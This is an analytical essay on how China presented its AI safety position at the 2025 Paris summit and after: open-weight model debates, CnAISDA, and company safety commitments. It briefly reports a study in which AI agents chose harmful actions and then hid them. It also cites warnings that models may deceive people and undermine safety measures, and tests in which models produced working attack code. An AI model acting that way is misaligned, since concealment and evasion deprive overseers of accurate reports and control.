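Supporters of the broader agenda worried about other problems. Cao (2025) reported in *China pursues AI to benefit all* that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned in Paris of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Macron argued that AI needed rules to advance. According to Stieffatre in *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, he wanted a "framework of trust" to protect privacy and prevent the use of AI for "mass control". For a government without chips or trained researchers, access to AI may well be more pressing than the behaviour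 of a future frontier model.

This justifies discussing access, jobs and energy at the summit, but it doesn't explain why the safety paragraph had to be so weak. The signatories could easily have repeated a sentence from the Bletchley Declaration, since most of the larger countries among them had already agreed to it.

### Did China sign because it cares more about safety?

Because China signed the statement and the United States and Britain did not, the list of signatories can look like a ranking of governments by their concern for safety. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) described the statement as a pledge to promote responsible AI and the Trump administration as the "glaring outlier". Cao, writing for the state-owned *China Daily*, cited the American absence to argue that Xi's Initiative had become more relevant.

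The statement is a poor basis for ranking governments by their concern about AI safety. China made no new safety commitments by signing, and it got several things it wanted: help for developing countries, a role for the UN, support for open models and publicity for its own conference. It would have had good reasons to sign even if it had no interest in catastrophic risk. Britain refused to sign partly because it thought the text was too weak on security.

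Zhang's rank, higher than that of China's envoy to Bletchley, is better evidence that China took the summit seriously. But China may have sent a vice premier because Paris was a meeting of leaders, because Beijing wanted to cultivate President Macron, the host, or because DeepSeek's recent success had given China something to show off.

The wording on human rights is more surprising. Adamson and Madhani called China's signature a "surprise move" because of its human rights record. The state-run China Daily (2025) repeated the phrase "human rights-based" in its English report. Still, China had accepted similar language before, since the Bletchley Declaration also referred to the protection of human rights. The Paris statement doesn't define the term or provide any means of enforcing it. A government can also accept the phrase without taking a view on whether people might lose control of advanced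 AI.

China's signature is therefore good evidence that it wanted to take part in international AI governance, but weak evidence of its views on safety. Ding's answer in Davos is better evidence of those views because he described a danger and asked for strong rules to deal with it.

### China's position after Paris

In July 2025, at the Shanghai conference listed in the Paris statement, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan has more on safety than the statement, including calls for timely risk assessments and a system for testing AI, but most of its thirteen points concern development, infrastructure, open-source cooperation and help for poorer countries. In November 2025 the Chinese government was still promoting its 2023 Initiative, which opens by warning that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee.

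The Paris signatures are a poor measure of each country's concern for safety. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and Britain joined China in signing the closing declaration. Yet in the same month the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, which suggests that its decision to sign did not reflect a sharp rise in concern for safety.

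In July 2026, Xi attended China's World AI Conference in person for the first time, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), which presents his speech as part of an effort to challenge American dominance. Xi said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" (Global Times, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*, 2026). In Paris, Zhang had made much the same appeal for shared development.

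## How Chinese scholars presented China's safety position in Paris

Zhang Guoqing named no specific danger from AI in his published remarks, so scholars did most of the talking about safety among the Chinese participants in Paris. The best known was Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain who now works at Tsinghua University. On 10 February she shared a panel with Bengio at a forum run by the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank.

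### Fu Ying's three levels of concern

According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked Bengio for the "very, very long" report, said the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages and admitted that she had not finished it. Her research centre, Tsinghua CISS, published *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) five days later without the joke. In the published remarks, she says the report "received much attention in China" and praises the experts' line that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes.

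The BBC wanted to report a clash and the centre a courteous exchange, and both probably happened. But the line Fu praised is about political choice, so someone could agree with it without accepting any of the report's claims about how dangerous AI is. There is little other evidence that the report drew much attention in China.

Fu said that people in China mostly think about AI safety on two levels, and then added a third.

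The first is the risk from applications. AI is spreading quickly through Chinese finance, healthcare and city management. "The Chinese move faster", she said on the panel, "but it's full of problems". She pointed to the regulations China has already issued and to new companies that specialise in AI safety.

Fu's second level is the risk from the technology's future development. She cited the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Bletchley Declaration and a UN resolution that China sponsored in 2024 as evidence that China takes this risk seriously. The resolution is weak evidence, since it is about helping countries build AI capacity. Her centre's text also says that China follows discussions of the risks of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The newspaper version, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical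 interference* (Fu, 2025), refers instead to "generative AI", which covers any chatbot. This may be an editing slip, but it turns a statement about extreme risk into one about ordinary products.

The third level is geopolitical interference, by which Fu meant American efforts to block China's technological progress. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that if countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, the machines would be more likely to win. Zhao's *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together* quotes a more confident version of her argument for cooperation: if the two countries cooperate, "they can always find a way to control the machine".

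The International AI Safety Report had also warned that rivalry pushes countries to accept larger risks, so the third level is a safety concern as well as a diplomatic complaint. But cooperation might not be enough, because friendly governments could still fail to solve the technical problem of controlling AI.

### The dispute over open models

Fu and Bengio disagreed most clearly about whether developers should release their models openly. Fu argued that openness gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems", and that the secrecy of the large American companies was more worrying. Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models. However, he conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek than in ChatGPT, and Fu acknowledged in her article that open source "carries risks".

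The scholars used the term "open source", but DeepSeek and most other leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, and outsiders usually cannot see all the data used to train them.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report treated open release as a trade-off. Open weights let researchers study and improve models they could not afford to train, which supports Fu's position. But a developer cannot recall the copies or make users install a correction. The report suggested judging each release by its marginal risk, or how much it adds to the harm people could already do with closed models and other tools. The 2026 edition added that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, and that people can run these models where nobody is monitoring them, which makes misuse harder to prevent and trace.

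Fu's argument therefore applies better to finding faults than to fixing them. When programmers repair a flaw in ordinary open-source software, most users want the new version, but a criminal who has downloaded a model that helps with cyberattacks has good reason to keep the flawed one.

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, now called Z.AI. CAICT rated two of them high risk and nine medium risk, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. When testers asked for attack code in plain language, non-experts got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The tests support both sides, since open release makes this kind of independent testing easier, as Fu said,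 but the results are very close to what Bengio was worried about.

A more recent case is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which the British and American institutes jointly tested in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it was well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks but helped with them without resistance. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the release of the weights as upcoming, so the testers apparently found this lack of resistance before the weights were released.

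By late October, Moonshot had taken steps to limit the use of Kimi for cyber offence, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Whether such a precaution lasts after an open release depends on how the developer builds it in. Users can remove a safeguard from an open-weight model. Restoring knowledge that the model never learned would be harder, though users could train it on the missing material themselves.

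Bengio's argument is stronger where a model could help people do serious and irreversible harm, while Fu's is stronger for everyday faults. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, recommends releasing models in tiers and opening them only when there is credible evidence that developers can reduce the risks. That would keep most of the benefits Fu described, but companies such as Moonshot would have to supply the evidence.

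Chinese officials have not gone that far. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that they did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and notes that open models have put Chinese technology into use around the world. Fu's safety argument favours a policy that China has other strong reasons to want. However, in a sign of more caution, China's most influential AI standards body revised its safety framework in September 2025, partly in response to the global spread of open-source models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

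### The launch of CnAISDA

On the panel, Fu also announced that China now had its own equivalent of an AI safety institute. CnAISDA held its launch the next day, at an official side event of the summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight member institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Yi Zeng works
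- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both under the industry ministry

Singer and colleagues were surprised to see the last of these included, because it has done little work on AI. They suggest it may be there to represent industrial development or to provide administrative support. The Beijing safety institute that Zeng directs is not a member, although Zeng had presented a similar network at the United Nations in September 2024 and appears among CnAISDA's experts.

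Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's State Council, chaired the launch. According to the organisers' account, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, 2025), Xue described the association as a way to carry out Xi's 2023 Initiative and represent China in dealings with foreign institutes. Andrew Yao praised DeepSeek's low costs, mentioned "many risks and challenges" and said safety research in China was booming. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua computer scientist, described five stages towards artificial general intelligence, the last being consciousness, and placed current systems between the second and third. Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua law professor, said attention to safety should create good conditions for innovation and not be an excuse to sacrifice development.

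The strongest warnings in the organisers' report came from foreign guests. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted powerful systems to pass safety tests before release, as medicines and nuclear plants do. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of a Canadian think tank, argued that preventing loss of control depends mostly on the few countries with the most advanced AI, and that the UN's role is limited. His view is at odds with the position of the Chinese government, which wants the UN to have the central role.

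Yao's mild speech in Paris is a poor guide to his own views. In Shanghai in July 2024, he compared AI to a new species much more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

Zeng was more critical in a television interview in Paris. In *Paris AI Summit*, ap Dafydd (2025) quoted him as saying that many companies now chose not to talk about ethics and safety, which was "completely wrong". He also insisted that developers can build very powerful AI and still keep it safe, and called this "scientifically solid", which is too confident. A month later, researchers from two CnAISDA members, Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, reported on 14,400 simulated decisions by AI agents in situations such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI's summary, many of the 12 models chose harmful actions and then tried to hide them, and the models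 that reasoned better were often more dangerous.

### The six-point initiative

At the launch, the organisers presented a document with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. The UN would be the main forum for consultation, and safety institutes would share what they learn about common risks. Countries would work together against disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime. Scientists and governments would agree on risks and red lines, and set "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The other proposals cover shared information and standards, joint research on safety technology, and help for developing countries.

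The Paris statement has nothing comparable on extreme risks. The scholars had gone much further than the diplomats, but in a non-binding document that does not specify where any threshold should lie or who would act if a model crossed it.

The Chinese text is also a little weaker because it calls for early warning (预警) about such systems but leaves out "thresholds", which people have to define in advance and can later check. In both languages, the first proposal is that the international community should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. Nobody could do that reliably once a dangerous model's weights were public, so the proposal fits badly with Fu's defence of open release the day before.

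The association's English name is the AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name, 人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may emphasise safety for foreign audiences while the Chinese order keeps development first for domestic ones. They also think "association" may have been chosen to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. This may be reading too much into the wording, because the organisers' own English report puts development first in the headline and safety first at the end, and Fu called the body a "network" in English.

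### What Chinese companies promised

Two Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments around the time of the summit. Companies first made these voluntary commitments in Seoul in May 2024, when Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory. Signatories agree to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds for severe risk and explains what they will do if a model reaches one. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended side events, says the organisers added the two names to a website two days before the summit without announcing it.

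All three companies were also among the 17 that had signed a Chinese set of commitments in December 2024, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. CAICT and an industry alliance organised the commitments. The companies promised to fund safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and do research on frontier safety. Far more Chinese companies signed these commitments than the Seoul ones, but the Chinese commitments put less emphasis on defining thresholds, which outsiders can most easily hold a company to.

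CAICT published a revised version in July 2025, adding a promise to take part in international discussions and to prevent unspecified risks in "frontier fields". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) counted five new companies joining the original 17. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an October 2025 article written by the same people as the Carnegie study, says DeepSeek was absent from the second round, so the original signatures may not all have carried over. It also says that none of the three Chinese companies had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, although compliance was patchy elsewhere too.

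### Why did Beijing support CnAISDA?

Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The timing supports this view. When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, China was not one of its ten members, though some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had excluded China or China had no institute to send. An association that can talk to foreign institutes but has no power over Chinese developers lets China join these discussions while giving up very little.

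Geopolitechs offers a less flattering explanation: no single Chinese research institution led on AI safety, and the government had not decided what it wanted. A loose network would let the government put off choosing between institutions, an advantage Singer and colleagues also note. The two explanations are compatible.

This does not mean that the scholars were insincere. Yao and Zeng had warned about extreme risks before they had an association to promote, and Yao had done so in front of a Chinese audience. In July 2025 Yao, Xue and Fu signed the Shanghai Consensus with Bengio. It warned that future systems may deceive people and escape human control, and that some systems already show signs of undermining their creators' safety measures. Fu's signature is especially significant because in Paris she had discussed such risks mainly in terms of diplomacy.

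There is some evidence that China's leadership was also listening. The official account of a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025 referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the CnAISDA group may have influenced this, but they do not show that it did.

### What CnAISDA has done since

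CnAISDA's first major public event after Paris was a session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Huo Fupeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, said there that institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Until then, only the association's side had said this. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

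Three months later, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget, according to AI Frontiers, and was not equipped to do much research or testing of its own. Its members do the testing. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published an analysis of 18 leading models, covering risks ranging from biological weapons to self-replication. The laboratory used test software from the British institute. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in early 2026. CAICT then invited companies to register for a new round of assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

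Not all the members share Yao's urgency. In its November 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. It also observed that Chinese tests mainly check whether models comply with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks.

Links with foreign institutes have developed slowly. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. The listing doesn't forbid conversation, but it is likely to make American researchers wary of technical work with the academy.

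In July 2026 the association held a closed meeting in Shanghai on testing frontier AI and protecting critical infrastructure. More than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, reports that Yao named three main risks: misuse, loss of control over long periods and "cognitive erosion". The participants discussed how countries might recognise one another's safety standards. The organisers announced no joint tests, though the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together that month.
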